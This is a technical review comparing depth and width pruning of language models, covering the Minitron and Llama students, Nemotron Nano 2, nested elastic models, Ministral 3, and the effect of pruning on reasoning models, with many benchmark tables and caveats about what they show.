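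$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In LRC the entries can take any value, so each new channel can draw on all the old ones.

Hao and colleagues train the projections with three losses: KL divergence, next-token prediction and a "clone" loss, which compares the teacher's and student's activations inside each layer. The clone loss needs the teacher's outputs converted to the student's size. The projections already do this, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues needed an extra matrix. Among the seven activations compared, those inside the MLP mattered most. Leaving out the MLP's gate values raised the loss from 2.639 to 2.677, while leaving out any one of the attention terms did not raise it.

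LRC needed only 10 to 20 billion tokens. Although the teacher is frozen, much of the student still has to be trained. A student of about 1.5 billion parameters had 0.93 billion trainable ones, or 0.53 billion when several matrices shared a projection. LRC's main results come from nine tests with fixed answer options, none in mathematics or code. A later paper by He and colleagues found that LRC students lose most of their multi-step reasoning, and attributed this to the random starting values of the projections. Their version starts from a selection matrix like the one above, choosing the channels by activation scores from a small calibration set, and then trains the projections as before.

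## At the same size, which student is better and which is faster?

To compare depth with width fairly, a researcher has to cut one teacher both ways, train the two students alike and give them the same tests. Sreenivas and colleagues came closest to this in 2024 with two Llama students of about 4.5 billion parameters. One had half the teacher's layers, and the other had all the layers but was narrower. Both trained on the same number of tokens, with the same learning rates, batch size and text length.

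### Scores before and after tuning

Before any instruction tuning, the models scored as follows:

| Test | Teacher | Shallower | Narrower | Retention, shallower | Retention, narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 77.3 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 93% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 | 89% | 93% |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 90% | 93% |
| MBPP | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 73% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 | 35% | 85% |

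The narrower student leads by 1.4 to 2.9 points on the first three tests, which are multiple choice, and by 24 points on GSM8K. Of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the teacher solved 641, the narrower student 544 and the shallower one 221.

The code results look more like the multiple-choice results than the mathematics results, even though writing a program also takes several steps. Both students lost about a quarter of the teacher's MBPP score, and they differ by only 1.7 points, or 8 or 9 of the test's 500 problems. So removing layers severely damaged worked arithmetic, but there is much weaker evidence that it harms reasoning in general more than reducing width does.

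Sreenivas and colleagues then tuned both students in the same way, first with supervised training on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and finally with two rounds of preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table below adds HumanEval and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

| Test, after tuning | Teacher | Shallower | Narrower | Retention, shallower | Retention, narrower |
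|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 88% | 86% |
| GSM8K | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 | 85% | 95% |
| MBPP | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 | 83% | 89% |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 | 59% | 65% |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 66.8 | 79.5 | 83% | 99% |

After tuning, the shallower student's GSM8K score more than quadrupled from 16.8, and the gap between the students fell from 24 points to 9. The base score was a poor guide to what this student could do after more training. However, the base models were given five solved examples in the test and the tuned models none, and the tuning data included mathematics.

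After tuning, the shallower student went from 1.8 points behind on MMLU to 1.3 ahead. It also led by 32.6 to 30.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, though neither student scored far above the 25 expected from guessing. The gap in code grew slightly, to between 4 and 5 points on both tests, or 7 of 164 problems on HumanEval. The largest gap was on IFEval, where the shallower student trailed by almost 13 points.

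An earlier round of tuning gave similar results. NVIDIA reported that the narrower student scored higher on IFEval, 52.4 to 42.6, while the shallower one was slightly better at calling software functions, 66.8 to 64.9. The shallower student kept a slight lead on function calling after the later tuning. These differences probably don't come from chance in a single tuning run, although both rounds started from the same two base models.

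Retention is harder to interpret after tuning. The teacher's column now gives scores for Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the percentages also reflect differences between Meta's tuning recipe and NVIDIA's. On a newer version of the function-calling test, both students beat Meta's model by more than 10 points, which pruning is very unlikely to explain. Comparing the students with each other avoids this problem.

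### What could have tilted the comparison

There was only one run of each student. Nobody knows how much the scores would change if NVIDIA trained the same two shapes again on the same data in a different order. The error from the limited number of test questions is easier to estimate. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

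For the base models, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on MBPP and 0.6 on MMLU. The 24-point gap on GSM8K is about 14 times its standard error, while the gap on MBPP is smaller than its standard error. The MMLU gaps are two to three times the standard error, so they probably aren't due to the choice of questions, but a second training run could still reverse them. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Shrestha and colleagues later measured 23.9 on GSM8K for the same public shallow model, 7 points above NVIDIA's figure.

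Other features of the experiment favoured the narrower student. Sreenivas and colleagues used accuracy on WinoGrande to choose which 16 layers to remove. Removing a different block of 16 might have preserved more arithmetic ability while scoring a point or two lower on that test, but they did not search for one. The narrower student has the same hidden size and MLP size as an earlier NVIDIA model, Minitron 4B, whose shape Muralidharan and colleagues chose after briefly training 18 candidates.

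The shallower Llama student also trained on logits alone, although Muralidharan and colleagues advise matching intermediate states as well when many layers are removed. NVIDIA repeated that advice in the post announcing the Llama pair. In the Nemotron experiments, matching intermediate states lowered the loss of a 16-layer student by only 0.014. A narrower student of the same teacher finished 0.106 lower, at 2.049, after the same 1.8 billion tokens, even though it had 7.7 billion parameters and the shallower one had 9.4 billion. Matching intermediate states would have closed about an eighth of that gap. How much it would have raised the Llama student's GSM8K score is unknown, since loss and benchmark scores don't always improve together.

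These choices could account for some of the 24 points, but they are unlikely to account for all of them. The Nemotron losses, which come from a different teacher, also favor narrowing a model over removing layers, as does a study from outside NVIDIA. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) cut the language part of three models that answer questions about images, removing either whole layers, ranked by block influence, or attention heads and MLP neurons. With little or no recovery training, the narrower models generally performed better, and removing layers did disproportionate damage on tests of complex reasoning. Even so, Huang and colleagues recommend removing layers for cuts of up to about 30% when a developer can retrain only the small component that feeds image features to the language model.

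*Compression Trinity* (2026) provides the main evidence against a general advantage for width. It compares cutting depth with cutting width on Llama 2 7B and on the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2. Preliminary loss curves during retraining showed no significant difference, and in some cases the shallower model was ahead. The width cut halved the MLPs and left attention intact, which may not be the best way to narrow a model, since Muralidharan and colleagues got better results after training when they trimmed channels too. The experiment also measured only loss. Similar loss curves would not rule out a large difference in mathematics, because the students in the Llama pair were close on most tests but far apart on one.

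### When the width cut goes deeper

The narrower Llama student kept 85% of its teacher's GSM8K score, but a narrower model can lose much more than that. Both of the students that Muralidharan and colleagues cut from Nemotron-4 15B kept all 32 of its layers:

| | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 6,144 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| MLP size | 24,576 | 16,384 | 9,216 |
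| Attention heads | 48 | 48 | 24 |
| Parameters outside the token tables | 12.5B | 6.2B | 2.6B |
| MMLU | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 |
| HellaSwag | 84.6 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 |
| MBPP | 38.0 | 35.2 | 28.2 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 |

Minitron 4B kept all of its teacher's layers, but it retained only 50% of its teacher's score on GSM8K, compared with 88% on MMLU. Code fell in between, at 74% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Keeping the depth is evidently not enough to protect mathematics, although the pattern is milder than in the shallower Llama student.

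The amount removed differs a great deal between these students, and the token tables hide some of it. Nemotron's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so its tables take up a large share of a small model. Leaving them out gives a fairer comparison:

| Student | Cut | Parameters removed, outside the token tables | GSM8K retention | MMLU retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | Width | 50% | 106% | 96% |
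| Narrower Llama | Width | 47% | 85% | 93% |
| Shallower Llama | Depth | 50% | 35% | 90% |
| Minitron 4B | Width | 79% | 50% | 88% |

After losing about half of the parameters, the two narrower students kept most or all of their teachers' mathematical performance, while the shallower one kept about a third. Reducing width caused comparable damage only when it removed nearly four fifths of the parameters. The comparison is approximate because the students came from two teachers and were trained on different data, but the differences are large.

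Minitron 8B beat a teacher twice its size on GSM8K. Sreenivas and colleagues also saw a student beat its teacher when they narrowed Mistral NeMo 12B to 8 billion parameters, keeping all 40 layers and training the student on 380 billion tokens. The student scored 58.5 on GSM8K, at least 2 points more than its teacher scored either before or after correction. On HumanEval it scored 36.2, against the teacher's 23.8. They suspect the training data explains these gains, although the student was trained on the distillation loss alone.

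If the data can lift a student above its teacher, a student that retains nearly 100% of its teacher's score may still have lost several points to pruning and regained them from the new data. The same problem affects the Llama students' 85% and 35%, which are measured against the original model. The corrected teacher would be a better baseline, but Sreenivas and colleagues give no benchmark scores for it. The gap between the two students is safer evidence because both trained on the same data.

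Base scores also don't reliably predict how two pruned models will compare after tuning. Minitron 4B led the shallower Llama student on GSM8K before tuning, 24.1 to 16.8, but trailed it afterward, 65.1 to 71.1. The tuning recipes may have differed, and the Llama student had more parameters in its layers.

### What removing layers buys

The shallower student is faster. Sreenivas and colleagues measured how many requests per second each model completed on a single H100 GPU with numbers stored in 8 bits. On average across several combinations of input and output length, the shallower student completed 2.7 times as many requests as the teacher, and the narrower one completed 1.8 times as many.

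The teacher processed 32 texts at a time and each student 64, since a smaller model leaves more memory free for text. Part of both students' speed-up over the teacher therefore comes from the larger batch, which helps explain how a model with half the layers could be more than twice as fast. The two students ran under identical conditions, so their speeds can be compared directly, and the shallower one was 1.5 times as fast as the other.

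Layers also determine how much memory a long text needs. While generating, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute them again. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long, so every token takes up

$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 32 = 65{,}536$$

numbers across the 32 layers. The narrower student kept all its layers and all its attention heads, so it stores exactly as many. The shallower one stores half. For a single text of 128,000 tokens at two bytes per number, that is 16.8 gigabytes for the narrower student and 8.4 for the shallower. Width reduction could shrink this store only by removing sets of keys and values, which Sreenivas and colleagues chose not to do.

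Comparing students with the same number of parameters therefore gives the narrower one an advantage it would not have if they were matched for speed. A developer with a fixed limit on response time should compare the 16-layer student with a 32-layer model small enough to run equally fast. That model would have to be even narrower, and a very large cut in width can harm mathematical ability, as Minitron 4B shows. Sreenivas and colleagues did not build such a model, so their experiment does not show which student is better at equal speed.

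NVIDIA made a comparison closer to this in 2025, in a post on its Model Optimizer software. It removed 12 of the 36 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, leaving about 6 billion parameters, and distilled the result on roughly 90 billion tokens, which took about 6,000 processor-hours. The 24-layer student ran 30% faster than Qwen3-4B, which has fewer parameters but 36 layers. It also scored higher on the exam questions in MMLU, with 72.5 to Qwen3-4B's 70.0.

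However, MMLU is the only accuracy score in the post, and shallow students do well on it. The shallower Llama student kept 90% of its teacher's MMLU score but lost nearly two thirds of its teacher's GSM8K score. NVIDIA notes that the Qwen3 students would need more training to be used for reasoning. The post explains how to make a narrower 6B student from the same teacher, with a hidden size of 3,584 and an MLP size of 9,216, but gives no scores for it.

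### What developers have built since

Most later developers have removed fewer than half the layers. The Qwen3 student lost a third, Mistral's smallest Ministral 3 model has about a third fewer than its parent, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 lost only a tenth.

Earlier experiments had suggested that removing a few layers does a model little harm. When Muralidharan and colleagues removed Nemotron's layers one at a time, with some distillation after each removal, its MMLU score stayed fairly steady down to 26 of the 32 layers but had fallen sharply by 20. Its HellaSwag score began to fall after about one layer was removed. In a separate test, they removed four layers and narrowed the rest to make an 8B student. After brief training, its loss was 2.062, almost as low as the 2.049 for the student that was only narrowed.

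#### Nemotron Nano 2

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* describes compressing a 12B reasoning model into a student that had to handle texts of 128,000 tokens on an A10G, a processor with about 22 gibibytes of memory. The teacher's weights alone took up 22.9 gibibytes. The model is a hybrid in which most token-mixing layers are of a type called Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of storing every key and value. NVIDIA counts each Mamba, attention or MLP block as a separate layer, so the teacher's 62 layers correspond to about 31 in Llama.

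To decide how many layers to keep, NVIDIA left the width alone and distilled three versions on 6 billion tokens each:

| Layers kept, of 62 | Average accuracy on reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| 56 | 51.48 |
| 54 | 47.35 |
| 52 | 44.92 |

Removing four more layers lowered the score by 6.6 points. NVIDIA judged this drop too large and fixed the depth at 56 layers, the only explicit minimum in these later projects. The evidence for that number is limited. The 52-layer version also has fewer parameters, so some of the drop would occur with any further cut. The search only considered removing between 6 and 10 layers, so 56 layers was the mildest cut available. All three versions were still far from fully trained after 6 billion tokens.

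The remaining reduction came from width. NVIDIA distilled three 56-layer candidates of nearly equal size on 19 billion tokens:

| Hidden size | MLP size | Mamba heads | Parameters | Reasoning accuracy | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,480 | 17,920 | 112 | 8.92B | 59.07 | 1.03 |
| 4,480 | 15,680 | 128 | 8.89B | 63.02 | 1.00 |
| 4,800 | 14,400 | 120 | 8.97B | 62.94 | 1.00 |

The first candidate has more MLP neurons than the second but fewer Mamba heads. That exchange made it 3% faster but 4 points less accurate. "Width" covers several dimensions, and which ones are cut can matter about as much to reasoning as removing two layers did in the first experiment. NVIDIA chose the second candidate, which kept every Mamba head and reduced the hidden size (originally 5,120) and the MLP size (originally 20,480).

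#### Several sizes in one model

NVIDIA later trained students of several sizes together. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) started from the same 12B reasoning model and trained one set of weights that also contains a 9B and a 6B model. They ranked the layers, channels, heads and neurons by importance, so that a smaller model always uses the top-ranked parts of a larger one. A small network called a router learned how much of each dimension to keep at each size. The original 12B model was the teacher throughout, and training used 110 billion tokens in total.

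Their results can be compared with those of the separately pruned Nemotron Nano 2. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and LiveCodeBench is a set of competition-style programming problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 12B | 97.50 | 72.50 | 67.61 | 78.47 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | 97.30 | 71.43 | 67.30 | 73.61 |
| Nested 9B | 97.25 | 75.42 | 66.82 | 73.45 |
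| Nested 6B | 96.50 | 68.13 | 60.95 | 66.65 |

The 6B model kept more of the original's mathematical ability than its knowledge, with 94% of its AIME score and 85% of its MMLU-Pro score. Both small students in 2024 showed the opposite pattern. AIME has few problems, so a difference of 3 or 4 points means little, even when scores are averaged over repeated attempts. The drop of almost 12 points on MMLU-Pro is much more reliable.

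The routers could remove both layers and width, so these scores compare models by size rather than by depth. The scores also depend heavily on the length of the training texts. After a first stage on texts of about 8,000 tokens, the 6B model scored 56.9 on AIME 2025. A second stage on texts of about 49,000 tokens raised its score by 11 points, but raised the 12B model's by only 3. If Taghibakhshi and colleagues had stopped after the first stage, the smaller model would have seemed to lose far more of its reasoning.

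The successor, *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), relies on width. It applies the method to a 30B mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. The paper describes a way to switch layers off, but its routers control the hidden size, the heads, the MLP neurons and the number of experts, not the depth.

| Model | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Throughput |
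|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30B | 87.92 | 78.86 | 73.11 | 71.75 | 1.0 |
| Nested 23B | 85.63 | 76.07 | 69.82 | 67.30 | 1.8 |
| Nested 12B | 78.54 | 68.28 | 57.39 | 55.24 | 2.4 |

The 12B model retained 89% on AIME and 87% on MMLU-Pro, but only 77% on LiveCodeBench. These uneven losses are another reason not to treat "reasoning" as one ability that a cut either preserves or destroys. The throughput figures weaken the case for removing layers, at least for an operator who serves many users at once. The smallest model ran 2.4 times as fast as the full-sized model, largely because it left room for 224 texts at a time instead of 36. A larger batch doesn't help one user waiting for one answer, and the number of layers still determines much of that user's delay.

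#### Ministral 3

Mistral's 14B student has 40 layers, the same number as the 24B parent according to the parent's published configuration, so only the later cuts reduced depth as well as width. *Ministral 3* gives scores for the base models and, separately, for versions that Mistral trained to reason at length:

| | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 | 40 | 34 | 26 |
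| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MBPP | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME 2025, reasoning version | | 85.0 | 78.7 | 72.1 |

The 26-layer student scored 4 points higher than a parent eight times its size on MATH, the larger set of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes, but 20 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The student's shape cannot explain such a gain in mathematics. Mistral trained these models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, at least ten times as many as the Llama students saw. Mistral also found that changing only the teacher could raise mathematics scores without changing recall.

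Among the students, scores fall steadily from 40 layers to 26, but width and total size fall too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. It does show that 26 layers are enough for hard mathematics after sufficient training. In Mistral's own tests, the 3B reasoning model scored 72.1 on AIME 2025, slightly above the 69.7 of Alibaba's 4B Qwen3-VL model. Both figures are pass@16, which normally counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so they are not comparable with NVIDIA's AIME scores.

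The 3B model was also the hardest to train for reasoning. After ordinary supervised training on reasoning traces, its outputs were too long and repetitive, and some never ended. Mistral reduced the problem by distilling from the logits of Magistral Small 1.2, one of its larger reasoning models, before starting reinforcement learning. The 3B model has the fewest layers, the smallest hidden size and the fewest parameters of the three, and any of these could be the cause.

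## Do models that reason at length lose more when they are cut?

The Llama and Nemotron students of 2024 came from models that answer directly or after a short solution. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives a pruned version many more chances to make a mistake. In January 2026, Ding and colleagues pruned two models built on Llama 3.1 8B to test whether pruning harms reasoning models more. One was Tulu 3, an openly documented model trained to follow instructions. They made the other by training Meta's instruction-tuned Llama on OpenThoughts, a public collection of long reasoning traces.

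They cut both models by 20%, 40% and 60%, using four methods that remove layers and two that reduce width. To rank layers, ShortGPT uses block influence, Shortened-PPL uses perplexity, Shortened-Taylor uses gradients, and SLEB recomputes its scores after each removal. To reduce width, LLM-Pruner deletes groups of attention and MLP weights with low gradient-based scores. SliceGPT shrinks the hidden size using principal component analysis, as Mistral later did for Ministral 3.

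Every pruned model then went through recovery training with LoRA, in batches of 16 examples. This training lasted 10,000 steps for the instruction model and at most 3,000 for the reasoning model, so the reasoning model was trained on less than a third as many examples.

### Matching the data to the model

Earlier studies had calibrated and retrained pruned models on a wide variety of texts, often without giving a reason. Ding and colleagues used each model's own training data for both steps. They justified this by testing other combinations after a 20% cut. These are the results for the instruction model cut with SliceGPT, where C4 is general web text and Alpaca is a standard set of instructions:

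| Calibration data | Recovery data | Classification, 7 tests | IFEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Alpaca | 67.2 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| C4 | Tulu 3 | 66.3 | 51.2 | 19.9 |
| Tulu 3 | Alpaca | 67.9 | 49.5 | 69.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 69.6 |

The choice of calibration text hardly changed classification scores, but it determined whether the model could program. The loss of programming ability with web text came mostly from the text itself, though someone who calibrated on it would have attributed the loss to width reduction. The reasoning model also did best on GSM8K when both steps used its own training data.

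Calibration data had much less effect on depth pruning. ShortGPT removed the same six layers, 23 to 28, with all five calibration texts. This consistency may be specific to Llama. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that block influence also ranked Llama 3.1 8B's layers consistently, but that its ranking for Qwen3-8B changed with the calibration data. The first layers to remove were 20, 17 and 21 when it was calibrated on books, and 2, 3 and 1 on competition mathematics.

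### How much the two models lost

With matched data, the average losses relative to the unpruned models were as follows. The classification and generation results come from the instruction model, and the reasoning results come from the reasoning model.

| Tests | Unpruned score | 20%, depth | 20%, width | 40%, depth | 40%, width | 60%, depth | 60%, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 74.2 | 10% | 13% | 25% | 31% | 41% | 44% |
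| Generation | 62.4 | 23% | 22% | 56% | 42% | 76% | 64% |
| Reasoning | 35.7 | 44% | 50% | 85% | 78% | 94% | 95% |

At a 20% cut, the loss on reasoning was about four times the loss on classification. At 60%, either kind of cut removed almost all of the reasoning score.

However, the two models had no tests in common. The reasoning model was tested on MATH-500, AIME, LiveCodeBench, GPQA and JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The instruction model had easier questions, and it too lost more when it had to write its answers, including on factual questions. The table therefore can't separate the effect of writing long traces from that of harder tests. The reasoning model's shorter recovery training could also have widened the gap.

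The average also exaggerates how much mild pruning hurts performance in mathematics. The reasoning model solved only 6 of the 30 AIME problems before pruning and one or none after a 20% cut, so a difference of five or six problems produced a relative loss of at least 83%. On MATH-500, which has far more questions, the loss after a 20% cut was between 16% and 32%, depending on the method.

### Does depth matter more than width?

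Ding and colleagues conclude that at higher compression it is more important to preserve depth than width. The scores of the individual methods on the reasoning model give this only weak support:

| Method | Type | Average, 20% | MATH-500, 20% | JEEBench, 20% | Average, 40% | MATH-500, 40% | GPQA, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | | 35.7 | 71.8 | 32.3 | 35.7 | 71.8 | 42.4 |
| SLEB | Depth | 19.9 | 49.0 | 14.2 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 29.3 |
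| ShortGPT | Depth | 20.3 | 52.0 | 19.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Shortened-PPL | Depth | 20.5 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 13.6 |
| Shortened-Taylor | Depth | 19.9 | 53.4 | 19.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| LLM-Pruner | Width | 17.1 | 52.3 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| SliceGPT | Width | 18.5 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 29.0 | 25.0 |

At 20%, each of the four depth methods averaged higher than both width methods. Their advantage came largely from JEEBench. On MATH-500, SliceGPT scored highest, by almost 7 points.

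At 40%, only SliceGPT's results support preserving depth. LLM-Pruner, which also kept all the layers, averaged 4.7, about the same as three of the depth methods and well below SLEB's 8.5. Guessing on GPQA would add 5 points to these five-test averages, and most of SLEB's average comes from GPQA. On MATH-500, SliceGPT scored 29.0, while no depth method scored above 4.4. That difference is large, but it supports only one way of reducing width, because LLM-Pruner solved no MATH-500 problems.

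Ding and colleagues also tested dynamic methods, which keep all the layers but skip some of them for some tokens. With one of these, SkipGPT, the instruction model lost less than 5% of its classification and generation scores even when 60% of the computation was skipped. The reasoning model's MATH-500 score fell to zero when SkipGPT skipped 20%, and its outputs became repetitive and incoherent. With Mixture-of-Depths, which sends a fixed share of the tokens through each layer, it scored 33.7 on MATH-500 at 40%, higher than with SliceGPT. A method that works on an instruction model may therefore fail completely on a reasoning model, but skipping layers for some tokens doesn't always cause such a failure.

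### Three newer reasoning models

In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared depth and width pruning on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Mistral's Magistral Small. From each 40-layer model, they removed as many parameters as 7 or 9 layers contain, with no recovery training. Every method used the same calibration data, 24 traces that the unpruned model had generated on AIME 2024 problems.

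They proposed a method called LayerTrim, which narrows only the MLPs and leaves the attention alone. To remove the equivalent of $N$ layers, it picks the $2N$ layers with the lowest block influence and deletes neurons from their MLPs. The score for neuron $j$ is

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}[\phi_j^2]\; \|w_j\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ is its column in the last MLP matrix, which determines what the neuron adds to the stream. A neuron scores low if it is rarely active or if its activity has little effect on the output. At the 7-layer budget, LayerTrim cuts 14 of Qwen3-14B's MLPs from 17,408 neurons to 6,656 and leaves the other 26 intact.

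Average accuracy over AIME 2025, AIME 2026, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP+ was as follows:

| Method | Type | Qwen3-14B, 7 layers | Qwen3-14B, 9 layers | Phi-4, 7 layers | Phi-4, 9 layers | Magistral, 7 layers | Magistral, 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | | 76.7 | 76.7 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| ShortGPT | Depth | 6.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAP | Width | 53.6 | 44.9 | 42.4 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 10.6 |
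| RESP | Width | 65.0 | 58.3 | 49.9 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 24.3 |
| CoCurve | Width | 27.1 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 9.6 |
| LayerTrim | Width | 68.3 | 65.1 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 45.7 |

Two other depth methods did no better than ShortGPT. LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers, averaged zero on every model at both budgets, and GRASP, which replaces redundant layers with much smaller parts, never averaged more than 0.1. No model cut by a depth method solved an AIME problem. All of the width methods did better on average, though their scores differed by up to 52 points on the same model at the same budget.

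The near-zero scores come from models that were not trained after being cut. Ding and colleagues removed a similar share of Llama's layers, and after LoRA training the model still scored about 50 on MATH-500. Lim and colleagues therefore show that reducing width does much less immediate damage than removing layers, but they don't show which kind of student would be better after distillation.

LayerTrim's lead over RESP, the strongest alternative, comes mostly from code and science. For Qwen3-14B at the 9-layer budget, both methods average 60.0 over the two years of AIME, but on HumanEval LayerTrim scores 88.0 and RESP 62.0. Part of the HumanEval gap comes from the form of the answers, since 99.6% of LayerTrim's responses contained code that compiled and defined the requested function, compared with 85.0% of RESP's. Lim and colleagues also reimplemented RESP, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

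#### Which parts to narrow, and on what evidence

Lim and colleagues also removed about 1.5 billion parameters from different parts of Qwen3-14B:

| What they removed | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention modules | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Part of every attention module | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Whole MLPs | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Part of every MLP and attention module | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Part of every MLP | 62.2 | 55.4 |

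Narrowing the attention was as destructive as removing it. But 1.5 billion parameters is about 60% of this model's attention weights and only 14% of its MLP weights, so these results don't show that an attention weight matters more than an MLP weight. Removing whole MLPs brought the AIME score to zero, while narrowing all of them to cut roughly the same number of parameters left it at 62.2.

The calibration text mattered about as much. Qwen3-14B scored 0.0 on AIME 2025 when LayerTrim was calibrated on Wikipedia text, 22.2 when it was calibrated on the AIME 2024 problems without solutions, and 64.4 when it was calibrated on the model's own traces on those problems. *Think Before You Prune* (2025), which introduced RESP, also reports severe damage when the calibration data is general web text.

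A width cut based on the wrong calibration text can therefore look as bad as removing layers. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters, all from the MLPs. When they used a standard activation score computed on prompts, average accuracy on three years of AIME fell from 61.4 to 2.2 before recovery training. When they instead calibrated on the model's own responses, with extra weight on the tokens that pruning had damaged most, accuracy fell to 25.7.

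Keeping all the layers slowed the model only slightly in Lim and colleagues' tests. On one processor, handling one text at a time, Qwen3-14B took 38.0 milliseconds per token before pruning. At the 9-layer budget, it took 30.1 milliseconds after ShortGPT and 31.3 after LayerTrim. This 4% difference is far smaller than the speed difference between the two Llama students, though the shallower Llama student had lost half its layers.

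### Does more thinking still help?

A reasoning model normally does better when it generates more reasoning tokens. This could make up for accuracy lost to pruning, since a pruned model runs faster and can generate more tokens in the same time. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing one to three of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. They also tested s1.1-7B, which learned to reason from only 1,000 traces.

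They limited the thinking to between 512 and 8,192 tokens. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 without recovery training, averaged over three ways of removing or merging layers:

| Layers removed | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 14.8 |

In a different set-up, Jiang and colleagues measured 66.2 for the unpruned model. With one layer removed, longer thinking still raised the score by about 10 points. Wang and colleagues describe the benefit as completely collapsed after two or three layers are removed, which is a little too strong for these figures. The scores nearly double between the shortest and longest limits, although two smaller runs showed no further gain after 1,024 tokens. Even with 16 times as much thinking, the model missing two layers scored far below what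 the model missing one layer scored at 512 tokens. The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile, and with two layers removed, its accuracy stayed flat or fell as thinking got longer.

Repeated attempts helped somewhat more. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any solution was correct. The pruned models improved with more attempts, but those missing two or more layers remained well below the unpruned model even at 32. A user would also need some way to recognise the correct solution.

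Wang and colleagues gave the pruned models light recovery training, first on 1,000 traces, using LoRA or updating all the weights, and then on 10,000 traces, updating all the weights. Training on 10,000 traces worked best, and it helped most when two or three layers had been removed. It did not restore the original scores, and the gap to the unpruned model widened as the thinking limit rose. The 1,000 traces contain 4.7 million tokens, one twenty-thousandth of what each Llama student was trained on, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether training on a much larger scale would work.

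The results also depend on which layers are removed. After LoRA training on 1,000 traces, Qwen3-8B scored 20.0 on AIME 2024 without the two layers ranked lowest by block influence, and 56.7 without two layers near the end. These are the best scores from five learning rates, chosen on the same 30 problems, so they are too high. Without the two layers near the end, scores ranged from 20.0 to 56.7 across the five rates. The difference is still a reason not to treat the loss of two layers as a fixed breaking point. Removing layers one at a time showed that nearly all contribute to the gain from longer thinking.

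### Pruned models write more

Removing weights reduces the computation per token, but a reasoning model may then write more tokens. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) found an early and extreme case in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*. They set half the individual weights to zero in a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, without retraining it. When they calibrated the pruning on web text, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.6% to 74.4%, and the test took 135 minutes instead of 23. When they added the model's own reasoning traces to the calibration data, it scored 90.0% and took 35 minutes. Zeroing individual weights doesn't shrink the matrices, so a slowdown was more likely here than with structured pruning.

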